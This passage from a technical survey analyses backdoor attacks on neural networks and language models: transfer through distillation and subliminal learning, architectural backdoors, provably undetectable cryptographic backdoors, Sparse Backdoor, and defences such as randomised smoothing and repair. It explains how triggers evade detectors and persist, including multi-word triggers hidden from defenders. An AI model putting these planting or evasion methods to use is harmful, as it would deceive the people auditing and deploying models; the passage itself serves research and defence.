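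An attack that survives distillation must break one of these assumptions. Either the teacher's outputs on ordinary data differ from a clean teacher's, or the transfer data contain the trigger, or the student starts from weights related to the teacher's. (A trigger that fools clean students would also keep a high ASR, but then the student has inherited nothing.)

Even if a backdoor leaves a trace in the teacher's outputs, a defender may not be able to recognise it. Checking directly for a difference requires a clean teacher to compare against, and a defender who had one would distil that instead. Clean teachers trained from different random starts also disagree on some inputs, so a disagreement alone is only weak evidence of a backdoor.

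Ordinary backdoors usually do not survive distillation. *INK* (2023) tested four earlier image attacks under several kinds of distillation, and all four usually failed to transfer to the student model. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing attacks on large language models usually fail to transfer too, because their triggers use words that rarely occur in normal text.

### Triggers in the transfer data

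An attacker who can alter the transfer data doesn't need a backdoored teacher. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) added images that carried the trigger and were also manipulated so that a clean teacher put them in the target class. The student learned the backdoor and stayed competitive on clean images. However, the defender holds the transfer data and can search it for poisoned images.

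The trigger can also be something that ordinary images already contain, as in the DAR attack by Lee and colleagues. The teacher then mislabels some of the clean transfer images, which poisons the student's training data. *INK* works this way too, and its students had an ASR similar to or higher than the teacher's.

Relabelling many training images can leave an obvious trace. In DAR's spatial version, the attacker relabelled 5% of ImageNet's training images as the target class, which normally holds about 0.1%. A teacher that learned these labels well would predict that class about fifty times as often as it should, and a defender could notice this just by counting its predictions.

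*Pay Attention to the Triggers* describes a backdoor that is harder to notice. Its triggers combine several words that are each common in popular public datasets, though the full combination need not appear there. Suppose the target behaviour has log-odds of −10 on ordinary prompts, and each of four trigger words adds 3. One word raises the probability from 0.005% to 0.09%, while all four raise it to 88%. A student trained on many prompts that contain one of the words could learn each word's contribution, and then show the behaviour when all four appear together. A defender reading the teacher's answers would almost never see the behaviour.

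The effects of the words won't add up so simply in real models, but *Pay Attention to the Triggers* reports that such backdoors transfer to the student and that the teacher remains stealthy. The attacker has to anticipate the data used for distillation, though partial knowledge of it was often enough.

When the data contain the full trigger, a high ASR doesn't show that the student got its backdoor from the teacher. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) studies models that refuse to answer when a prompt ends with a certain string. A student that refuses after any odd ending would also have a high ASR, so the paper measures selectivity, which is the refusal rate with the exact trigger minus the average rate with similar strings. With Llama and Gemma models, comparison models learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled students did, so the teacher added little. The teacher was essential,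 however, for a smaller Qwen student.

### Backdoors that appear only after distillation

The attacker can instead train the teacher so that its backdoor survives distillation. *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (ADBA; Ge et al., 2021) introduced this idea. The attacker simulates distillation with a "shadow" student and adjusts the teacher so that the student also learns the backdoor. The backdoor is active in the teacher, so a detector can look for it there.

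Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, tried to remove that weakness. Their attack, SCAR, also simulates a student, but it trains the teacher to classify triggered images correctly while the student gets them wrong. For comparison, they took an ADBA teacher and fine-tuned it to mask its backdoor. These are the results for a ResNet-50 teacher and three kinds of student, distilled on clean data by matching outputs (all in per cent):

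| Dataset | Attack | Teacher's clean accuracy | Teacher's ASR | MobileNet-V2 student's ASR | ShuffleNet-V2 student's ASR | EfficientViT student's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Masked ADBA | 90.58 | 6.88 | 92.87 | 81.02 | 30.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | SCAR | 92.47 | 1.50 | 99.94 | 99.02 | 86.31 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | Masked ADBA | 61.56 | 2.53 | 45.39 | 37.51 | 13.31 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | SCAR | 64.28 | 2.12 | 81.69 | 72.86 | 53.55 |

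Clean teachers scored 94.12% on CIFAR-10 and 70.08% on ImageNet, so SCAR lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 and 5.8 points. A buyer with a good baseline could notice the larger loss by testing 500 images. On CIFAR-10, the gap means the SCAR teacher and the clean one disagree on at least 165 of the 10,000 test images. Their outputs differ, as the argument requires, but a slightly less accurate clean teacher would differ from the original clean one as much.

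Chen and colleagues report that all seven detectors they ran on SCAR teachers failed. Three of them (Scale-up, MDTD and TED) look for triggered inputs that the model handles abnormally. The teacher classifies triggered inputs correctly, so these three had little to detect.

The results from trigger inversion are less clear. Neural Cleanse gave two classes of the VGG-19 teacher scores just above its threshold of 2, and BTI-DBF flagged both the VGG-19 and the ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues count these as failed detections because the detectors named the wrong target class, but a platform that rejects every flagged model would still have rejected these teachers. The paper doesn't report how often the same detectors flag clean models, so it's unclear whether these results should count as detection.

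A bigger doubt is whether the students inherit a backdoor at all. Before training the teacher, the SCAR attacker optimises the trigger to push images into the target class on a clean teacher and on a clean student distilled from it. The trigger should therefore work fairly well on students that have no backdoor. Chen and colleagues list an attack success rate of exactly 0 for every clean model, which is very unlikely to have been measured with this trigger.

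*BackWeak* (2025) argues that many attacks that simulate a student largely replace a real backdoor with a strong adversarial perturbation. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that any accurate model trained on the same kind of data is likely to be vulnerable to such a trigger. On this reading, the attacker has trained the teacher to resist the perturbation, and distillation on clean images doesn't pass that resistance on to the student.

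Two of their own results fit this reading. When the trigger was a plain white patch, no student had an ASR above 2.1%. When they repaired the teacher with Neural Attention Distillation or fine-pruning before distilling it, the student's ASR was still between 89% and 99.9%, as we would expect if the teacher had little effect on it.

However, leaving the simulated student out of the attack while keeping the optimised trigger lowered the real students' ASR by 16 to 72 points. A teacher trained only to resist the trigger may pass some of that resistance on to its students, which would exaggerate the difference. I think the trigger probably accounts for much of the ASR by itself, and the teacher's altered outputs increase it.

 

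Measuring the same trigger on clean students would settle how much each contributes.

Either way, the developer ends up with a student that misclassifies triggered images, and scanning the teacher may not detect the backdoor. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also scanning the student, where the trigger works.

### When the student shares the teacher's starting point

Developers of language models often fine-tune an existing model on the teacher's answers instead of starting from random weights, and the student and teacher may share a public base model. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect in this setting that they call subliminal learning. In their experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, they told a teacher to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers alone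 sometimes acquired the trait. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also appeared in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later work has passed on backdoors in the same way.

This doesn't contradict the distillation argument, because the student's starting weights are not independent of the teacher's. A short calculation shows why that matters. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's training change them by a small amount $\Delta$. On an input $x$, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output depends on each weight. One training step that pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by

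$$s=\eta J^\top J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, and it moves partly along it whenever the teacher's output has changed at all. With different starting weights, the student would have a different $J$ and the product could be negative. The calculation covers one small step and doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular behaviour.

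Using a different base model therefore reduces the risk but may not remove it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which ordinary text carried a trait between different architectures, which most attempts with numbers failed to do. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. If that is right, training all the weights should also reduce the effect.

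The statistics of the numbers can transmit much of the trait, even though the numbers look harmless to a reader. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. In small models, this kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. A defender who knew the normal frequencies could measure how far the teacher's frequencies differed from them.

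Defenders may also be able to disrupt the signal without finding it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal. Shuffling also changes which number comes first, so this result need not conflict with the random draws. Researchers have also recovered traits from the training data and from the change in the student's weights. Those traits were preferences that show all the time, and a backdoor that activates only on a trigger may be harder to recover.

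### Backdoors in the architecture

A defender who retrains from scratch on trusted data usually keeps the code that defines the network, though not the old weights or the teacher's outputs. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor placed in that code. It adds a connection from the input image to a late layer through fixed operations with no trainable weights. When the image contains a small checkerboard, these operations produce a large value that swamps the network's normal activity.

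On CIFAR-10, the best of 50 backdoored networks had a clean accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 81.4% without a backdoor. The checkerboard trigger reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing. The researchers then reset all of a backdoored network's weights and retrained it to recognise celebrities' faces. The trigger still reduced accuracy to chance, whereas backdoors planted in the weights had disappeared. But the attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer the network gave, and if the backdoor activated without the trigger during training, the network could learn to cancel it.

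Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed both limitations. The simplest version of their idea is

$$f^*(x)=f(x)\,\big(1-d(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is the ordinary network and $d$ is a fixed detector that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. With the trigger, the output is zero for every possible setting of the weights, so no amount of training can remove the backdoor. Without it, $f^*$ and $f$ are the same function and learn in the same way. Other versions force a particular class.

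All twelve backdoor types had an ASR of 100% and no loss of clean accuracy. Given the same random choices, training produced weights bit-for-bit identical to a clean network's, so a detector that reads only the weights has a distinguishing advantage of zero. Imperfect trigger detectors reduced accuracy by up to 2.2 points. Eleven of the twelve types also made the network 3.5% to 8% slower, and ten added between 6 and 22 lines of code. The backdoor is visible in that code to anyone who can recognise it.

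### Finding and removing architectural backdoors

Human reviewers mostly didn't recognise the backdoor. Langford and colleagues showed network code to 11 students and researchers, warned them about backdoors, and gave them two minutes per network. They identified the backdoor in 37% of the backdoored networks, often without much confidence, and suspected something in 40% of the clean ones. In an earlier round without the warning, they preferred the backdoored network to a clean one in a third of the comparisons.

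People were worse at finding backdoors in a more recent study, *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), which tested 14 people on two models that process images and text. After a warning, one person found the backdoor in one model, and nobody found it in the other. Both studies are small, and neither resembles a proper security audit.

Langford and colleagues also tried two chatbots in January 2024. GPT-3.5 found essentially nothing, while Google's Bard generally did better than the human reviewers but raised many false alarms. Current models read code far better, so automated review can probably do more now than these results suggest.

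A defender can narrow the search for a backdoor built into a network's architecture by considering where it could read its trigger. The attacker doesn't know what weights the victim will train, so the backdoor's trigger detector has to use a signal whose meaning doesn't depend on them, such as the raw input, the final output or the features of a frozen component. Langford and colleagues advise tracing these signals through the compiled computation graph, which lists the operations the computer runs. Some visualization tools show only components with trainable weights and would miss most of these backdoors. Tracing the graph will also produce false alarms, because large, harmless networks can look suspicious.

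Another defence adds one small trainable layer before the network and one after. These distort the trigger before it reaches the detector, and Langford and colleagues report that this disrupts their backdoors with only a minor loss of accuracy. The backdoor is still in the network, but the attacker no longer knows what input activates it.

Because the backdoored network's weights match a clean network's, the cleanest repair is to load them into a trusted copy of the same architecture. This removes the backdoor without retraining or loss of accuracy, but it only works for standard architectures such as ResNet18. If the attacker designed the architecture, there is no trusted copy, and the defender has to work out which operations the network needs.

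## Backdoors proved to be undetectable

Only a mathematical proof can show that a backdoor will escape detectors that nobody has built yet. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs, using tools from cryptography. Two papers from 2026 try to extend these results to the kinds of image networks used in practice.

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. It then sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the requested amount. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy but may have no practical way to find out that the key exists.

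### What undetectability means

In the formal definition, the attacker's training procedure produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key. A second procedure uses the key to change an input slightly so that the classifier's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if every detector $A$ that runs in a practical amount of time satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|\le\text{negl}(n)$$

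where $h$ is a classifier from an honest training procedure and an output of 1 means that the detector flags the model. The left side is the distinguishing advantage. "Practical" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a security parameter such as the length of a signature. A negligible quantity, $\text{negl}(n)$, shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $n$.

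Black-box undetectability covers detectors that can only send inputs and read the answers, while white-box undetectability also covers detectors that read every weight. Like most cryptography, both rest on the unproven assumption that certain computing problems are hard.

### Why clean accuracy has to match

Consider a detector that tests the model on one random labelled example and flags it if the answer is wrong. Its true-positive rate is the average error rate of backdoored models, and its false-positive rate is that of clean ones. Its advantage is therefore

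$$\big|(1-\text{acc}(\tilde h))-(1-\text{acc}(h))\big|=\big|\text{acc}(h)-\text{acc}(\tilde h)\big|$$

This equals the gap in average clean accuracy. If no practical detector has more than a negligible advantage, the gap must be negligible too. Testing on more examples only makes a given gap easier to detect.

Formal stealth therefore includes clean accuracy, so an attacker who achieves it doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy on clean inputs. A model can have perfect clean accuracy and still have an obvious backdoor, so clean accuracy doesn't imply stealth. Whether an undetectable backdoor can also be persistent is a separate question.

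### A backdoor that checks a signature

The first construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The attacker treats each input as a message $w$, a single bit $y$ and a possible signature $\sigma$. The backdoored classifier is

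$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{class } y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so clean accuracy doesn't change. The attacker can sign any input by altering at most $n+1$ of its bits, where $n$ is the length of the signature.

A defender who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to see any difference between $\tilde h$ and $h$. Reading the weights doesn't help a defender forge one, because they contain only the public key. Trigger inversion therefore fails even with full access to the model. Collecting many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one either, which Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

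But a defender who reads the weights may recognise the part of the network that checks signatures, so this construction is only black-box undetectable. With suitable signatures, that part needs just four layers. It might be easy to overlook in a large network, but the proof doesn't cover that.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box constructions hide the backdoor in numbers that are supposed to be random. They apply to networks with a single hidden layer, in which training sets only the output weights and leaves the hidden weights at their random starting values.

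In the first version, based on a method called random Fourier features, each hidden unit computes

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a normal distribution. The attacker instead picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-cycles:

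$$\phi_i(x+s)\approx\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)+\pi\big)=-\phi_i(x)$$

Every hidden unit changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, and a two-class classifier gives the opposite answer. This works for any output weights that training finds, unless the input is extremely close to the boundary between the classes. The attacker can follow the client's training procedure exactly, on the client's own data, and tamper only with the random draws.

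The tampered weights look normally distributed to anyone who doesn't know $s$. Distinguishing them from weights that really are normally distributed is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Spectral detectors can't find the backdoor because the attacker poisons no data and the weights have no direction of unusually high variance.

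However, this backdoor is easy to copy. The trigger is always the same vector, so anyone who sees one input before and after the trigger is added can find it by subtracting one version from the other.

The second version uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The attacker draws the hidden weights with slightly more variance along a secret direction $\nu$ that involves only a few coordinates:

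$$g_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\,I+\theta\,\nu\nu^\top)$$

Adding a multiple of $\nu$ to the input makes the units' inputs vary more, which raises their total output and can push it past the classifier's threshold. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve sparse PCA, the problem of detecting such a direction. The guarantee is weaker than for the cosine version because, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out, a distinguisher's advantage tends to zero but need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

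### Surviving gradient descent

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can make any network immune to gradient descent, the method behind ordinary fine-tuning. The attacker combines three copies of the network with a unit that outputs their majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, and the other two still determine the majority. The output's derivative with respect to every weight is therefore zero, so gradient descent, which updates weights in proportion to the gradient, leaves them unchanged.

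Applying this to a network with a signature backdoor produces a model that is black-box undetectable, loses no clean accuracy and survives any amount of gradient descent. The three goals are therefore provably compatible, at least against a defender who can only query and fine-tune the model.

The result is less useful to an attacker than it sounds. The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, and gradient descent can hardly train any network of such units, backdoored or not. An owner would also notice that fine-tuning never improved the model, and could quickly see why by checking the gradients. The proof covers only losses that depend on the network's outputs, so it does not apply to weight decay, pruning or distillation.

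The signature backdoor often resists fine-tuning even without the three copies. The owner can't produce a valid signature, so the checking part always outputs "no". If the checking part ends in a ReLU unit, that unit stays at zero and passes no gradient back.

The guarantees combine as follows:

| Construction | Applies to | Undetectable to | Main assumption | Can others copy the trigger? | Proved to survive gradient descent? |
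|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any classifier | Defenders who send queries | One-way functions exist | No | Yes |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosines | Defenders who read the weights | Lattice problems are hard | Yes | No |
| Random ReLU | One hidden layer of ReLU units | Defenders who read the weights | Sparse PCA is hard | Yes | No |

None of the three constructions is both white-box undetectable and provably persistent, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether one could be. Adding the three copies of the network to a white-box construction would make the backdoor detectable, because an honestly trained network doesn't contain three identical copies of itself.

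### Sparse Backdoor and its noisy reference model

Image networks used in practice have many layers, and training changes all of their weights. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to arbitrary networks through program obfuscation, which scrambles code so that it still runs but reveals nothing else. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) argue that the kind of obfuscation required is still impractical. Their own attack, Sparse Backdoor, builds on the random ReLU construction.

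Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. In the sparse PCA detection problem, someone receives $t$ samples with $d$ coordinates each and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

$$\mathcal N(0,I)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathcal N(0,\,I+\theta\,vv^\top)$$

The unknown direction $v$ has only $k$ nonzero coordinates. If $\theta$ is large, ordinary PCA finds the direction easily. If $\theta$ is small, a defender could still try every set of coordinates, but there are about $2\times10^{38}$ ways to choose 22 out of 512. The attack relies on the assumption that no efficient method works when $k$ is at most about $\sqrt d$ and $\theta$ grows more slowly than $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$. Evidence for this comes from the planted clique problem, the task of deciding whether a random network of points contains a hidden, fully connected group.

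Sparse Backdoor changes only the last, fully connected layers of a trained network. In the final layer, each class $j$ has its own weights $w_j$, and the attacker replaces them with

$$\tilde w_j=w_j+\eta_j+\xi_j s$$

Here $\eta_j$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every coordinate, $s$ is a secret sparse direction, and $\xi_j$ is a random number with variance $\sigma^2$. The target class gets the largest $\xi_j$. The attacker also optimises a faint trigger that moves an image's features along $s$, raising the target class's score more than any other class's.

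To prove the backdoor undetectable, Choudhary and colleagues need a distribution of clean models to compare it with. Nobody knows the distribution of a trained network's weights, so they use the original network with only the noise added, $w_j+\eta_j$. Once $w_j$ is subtracted and the result is divided by $\tau$, telling the backdoored network from the noise-only one is exactly the sparse PCA problem with $\theta=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. A successful detector could therefore be used to solve sparse PCA, by adding that problem's samples to a trained network's weights. Their theorem is that every efficient detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider.

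This result is meaningful only if the noisy network counts as clean. Choudhary and colleagues prove that weak enough noise rarely changes the predicted class, and in their tests the noisy and original networks predicted the same class for 97.2% to 99.97% of images. They argue that any sound detector must accept both networks because the two behave alike.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that the noisy network is no longer a naturally occurring model. Honest suppliers have no reason to add such noise, so a defender who could recognise it could reject every model that had it, and would lose very little by wrongly rejecting a harmless one. The theorem doesn't rule out such a detector, though nobody has shown that one would work.

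### What Sparse Backdoor does to real networks

Choudhary and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). They used CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Each figure is a percentage averaged over ten runs. The fine-tuning made 20 passes over clean images amounting to about 1% of the training set, and changed only the fully connected layers.

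| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, backdoored | ASR | ASR of the same trigger on the original | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | 0.3 | Over 99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 1.8 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 18.6 | Over 99 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 28.6 | 71.1 |
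| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| SVHN, ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 0.4 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 2.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 1.2 | 56.2 |

The trigger has little effect on most of the original networks, so most of the attack success rate comes from the backdoor. The ViT lost less than 1.5 points of clean accuracy on every dataset, while the other two networks lost between 5.9 and 9.1. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in two cases and barely affected it in three others. The theorem covers only detection, so it gives no reason to expect the backdoor to persist.

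Three trigger-inversion detectors had a mean distinguishing advantage of 0.12 between the backdoored networks and the noisy reference networks. With ten networks of each kind per test, chance produces differences of that size, and they don't cancel out in the mean because it uses absolute values. Over all nine combinations, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of 90 backdoored networks and 31 of 90 clean ones, so it did not distinguish them. Unicorn did somewhat better, flagging 28 backdoored networks and 15 clean ones. On the ResNet-18 networks for house numbers, it flagged nine of ten backdoored networks and four of ten clean ones. Choudhary and colleagues ran no detector that inspects weights directly, although their theorem is about weights.

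### How a proof and an accuracy gap can coexist

A plain accuracy test might do much better than those detectors. On CIFAR-10, the noisy reference version of the ResNet-18 kept its accuracy of 86.8%, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3% and varied by about four points between runs. If that variation follows a bell curve, a defender who tests 500 images and flags any model below 82.5% would catch about four in five backdoored models and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the reference models, for an advantage of about 0.8.

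The usual weakness of this test is that a real buyer may not know what accuracy to expect. But the theorem is supposed to hold even against a defender who knows the original weights and has clean data, and that defender can measure the original accuracy.

The measurements don't contradict the theorem, because it is asymptotic. It describes what happens as layers grow wider, but gives neither a bound on the advantage at a width of 512, the size of the ResNet-18's final layer, nor the rate at which the advantage shrinks. If the theorem's conditions held as the networks grew, the accuracy gap would also have to disappear, by the argument about single test examples. The 8.5-point gap therefore suggests that the experiments are far from the conditions under which the guarantee is informative.

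The strength of the hidden signal, $\theta$, supports the same conclusion. For the ResNet-18, $k$ is 22 and there are ten classes, so $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$ is about 17, and the theorem requires $\theta$ to become small relative to this value. Choudhary and colleagues report values of $\theta$ between 419 and 1,164 times $k$, or roughly 9,200 to 25,600. They argue that this is compatible with the theorem because the ratio of $\theta$ to $k$ didn't rise systematically with width. But they tested only three widths, each from a different type of network, which is very little evidence for judging whether there is a trend.

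With values that large, a defender who has the original weights should be able to find the hidden signal with ordinary PCA. Once the defender subtracts the original weights, the noise in each class's weights has a squared length of about $512\,\tau^2$, spread evenly over 512 directions. The hidden signal adds at least $9{,}200\,\tau^2$ on average, all along one direction. This would matter if an attacker altered a well-known public model, since anyone could download the original and compare.

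The attack in the experiments also differs from the one in the proof. The hardness assumption concerns a random direction, but the experiments derive $s$ from the network's response to an optimised trigger. They also give the most negative values of $\xi_j$ to the target's strongest competitors, so these values depend on the original weights, whereas the proof treats them as independent of those weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue, perhaps correctly, that neither change helps a defender who doesn't know $s$, but the proof doesn't show this.

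### Using a direction the network already has

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes an attack that adds no noise and uses a direction in feature space that separates two classes. Any network that can tell the classes apart must have such a direction. The attacker finds one for a source class and a target class, keeps the largest tenth of its coordinates, and amplifies the weights of a late layer along it. An optimised trigger then moves source-class images along this direction until the network assigns them to the target class.

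The paper proves only a small part of its argument. If the layer's weights were independent and normally distributed, the amplification would produce exactly the kind of distribution found in the random ReLU construction. But training makes the weights depend on one another, and the direction isn't random, so a defender can estimate it. The paper therefore conjectures that no practical test can detect the change, at least when the defender has no clean model for comparison. It acknowledges that it doesn't prove white-box undetectability or give a well-defined range of strengths for which the conjecture should hold.

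The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as negligible. That is fair for the ViT, which lost 0.4 points on average over eight pairs of classes. The ResNet18 lost 4.3 points on average. Here are some of the results, in per cent, including three collections of medical images:

| Network and dataset | Source and target | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, backdoored | ASR of the trigger on the original | ASR with the backdoor |
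|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, BloodMNIST | Basophil to eosinophil | 98 | 98 | 19 | 96 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Deer to horse | 94 | 89 | 64 | 90 |
| ResNet18, DermaMNIST | Mole to vascular lesion | 77 | 71 | 89 | 95 |
| ResNet18, PathMNIST | Background to debris | 93 | 84 | 53 | 85 |
| ViT, BloodMNIST | Basophil to eosinophil | 99 | 99 | 0 | 89 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Car to truck | 95 | 94 | 91 | 95 |
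| ViT, PathMNIST | Fat to background | 94 | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| ViT, PathMNIST | Lymphocytes to debris | 94 | 91 | 28 | 87 |

A drop from 93% to 84% isn't negligible. The trigger also fools many networks that have no backdoor. Over all 16 combinations, it succeeded 53% of the time on the original network and 93% on the backdoored one, so the backdoor added about 40 percentage points overall, but only four for cars and trucks on the ViT.

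This baseline also changes the results on persistence. The paper concludes that no defence it tested neutralised the backdoor without ruining the model, but limiting the size of the weights removed almost all of the backdoor's contribution in two cases on the ResNet18 trained to recognise blood cells. For another pair of classes, it cut the ASR from 90% to 54%, and the same trigger had an ASR of 49% on the original network. For lymphocytes and debris, it left an ASR of 35%, against a baseline of 27%. Other backdoors did survive. After pruning, the basophil backdoor still had an ASR of 100% on the ResNet18 and 75% on the ViT, far above the baselines of 19% and 0%.

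One experiment varied only the strength of the amplification, $\theta$, for the basophil backdoor in the ResNet18:

| Strength $\theta$ | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.9 | 98.2 |
| 0.025 | 88.1 | 98.2 |
| 0.1 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| 0.25 | 98.6 | 97.4 |
| 0.5 | 99.9 | 92.3 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 80.7 |

Raising the strength to 0.1 gains the attacker more than 70 points of ASR without reducing clean accuracy. Raising it further adds the last three points of ASR but lowers clean accuracy by 17.5 points. An attacker who chooses $\theta$ well can therefore nearly avoid the trade-off.

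### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor can still repair every model as a precaution. Distillation into a new network should remove the signature backdoor, which is hidden because it responds only to inputs with a valid signature. Unless the attacker supplies the transfer data, those data will almost certainly contain no such input, so the student can't learn the backdoor.

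A client can defend against the random-feature constructions by supplying the random numbers or by drawing new ones and retraining. The client would need to check that the trainer used the client's numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs of correct computation for this, but these still require far more computation than the training itself. Sparse Backdoor leaves most of the network unchanged, so replacing the last layers with newly trained ones would discard all the weights that carry the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned those layers but didn't try replacing them.

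Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that leaves the weights alone. The defender adds random noise $t$ to an input many times and averages the model's answers:

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb E\,[h(x+t)],\qquad t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

For a model whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, they prove that

$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

This holds for every model, including one that an attacker designed. If $\sigma$ is eight times the size of the trigger, the trigger can change the averaged output by at most 0.48. But if the true answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, averaging can add an error of up to $2L\sigma\sqrt d$. The defender also has to guess how large the trigger might be, and an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use a larger trigger.

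In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) take this idea further by relying on structure in the true answers, which the attacker can't change. Suppose the correct output is a linear function, $w\cdot x$. Instead of asking the model about $x$, the defender picks a random $r$, asks about $x+r$ and $r$, and subtracts:

$$h(x+r)-h(r)=w\cdot(x+r)-w\cdot r=w\cdot x$$

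If $r$ varies widely enough, both queries look random, so the trigger in $x$ is very unlikely to activate the backdoor. A model that is wrong on 1% of such queries corrupts about 2% of these estimates, and taking the median of many estimates removes the effect. The defender needs neither the weights nor evidence of a backdoor. The paper proves such results for answers close to linear or polynomial functions, and for functions dominated by a few simple periodic patterns. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs has such a structure.

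*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. In its game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and changes a function's output on it, while keeping the output the same on almost all other inputs. The defender sees the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

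The defender can provably win efficiently whenever the functions are efficiently learnable. The defender in effect distills the suspect function by using it to label random inputs and learning a new function from those labels, then compares the two functions on the input in question. The random sample will almost certainly miss the trigger, so the new function gives the original answer on a triggered input, and the disagreement exposes the backdoor.

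They prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for general programs of practical size. Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, so the positive result doesn't guarantee a defence for these networks. The game also requires the attacker's method to work for a random trigger, whereas the attackers in this section choose their own triggers.

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. White-box undetectability even rules out one way of resisting repair. Repairing a model and then measuring its accuracy is a practical way to detect a backdoor, so any efficient repair must reduce an undetectably backdoored model's accuracy by almost exactly as much as a clean model's. An attacker who wants white-box undetectability therefore can't use Venom's method of making repairs ruin the model.

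A defender without the key still can't tell which models need the repair or whether it has worked, so they have to repair every model they receive and accept the loss of accuracy on the clean ones too.

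## Testing one attack against all three goals

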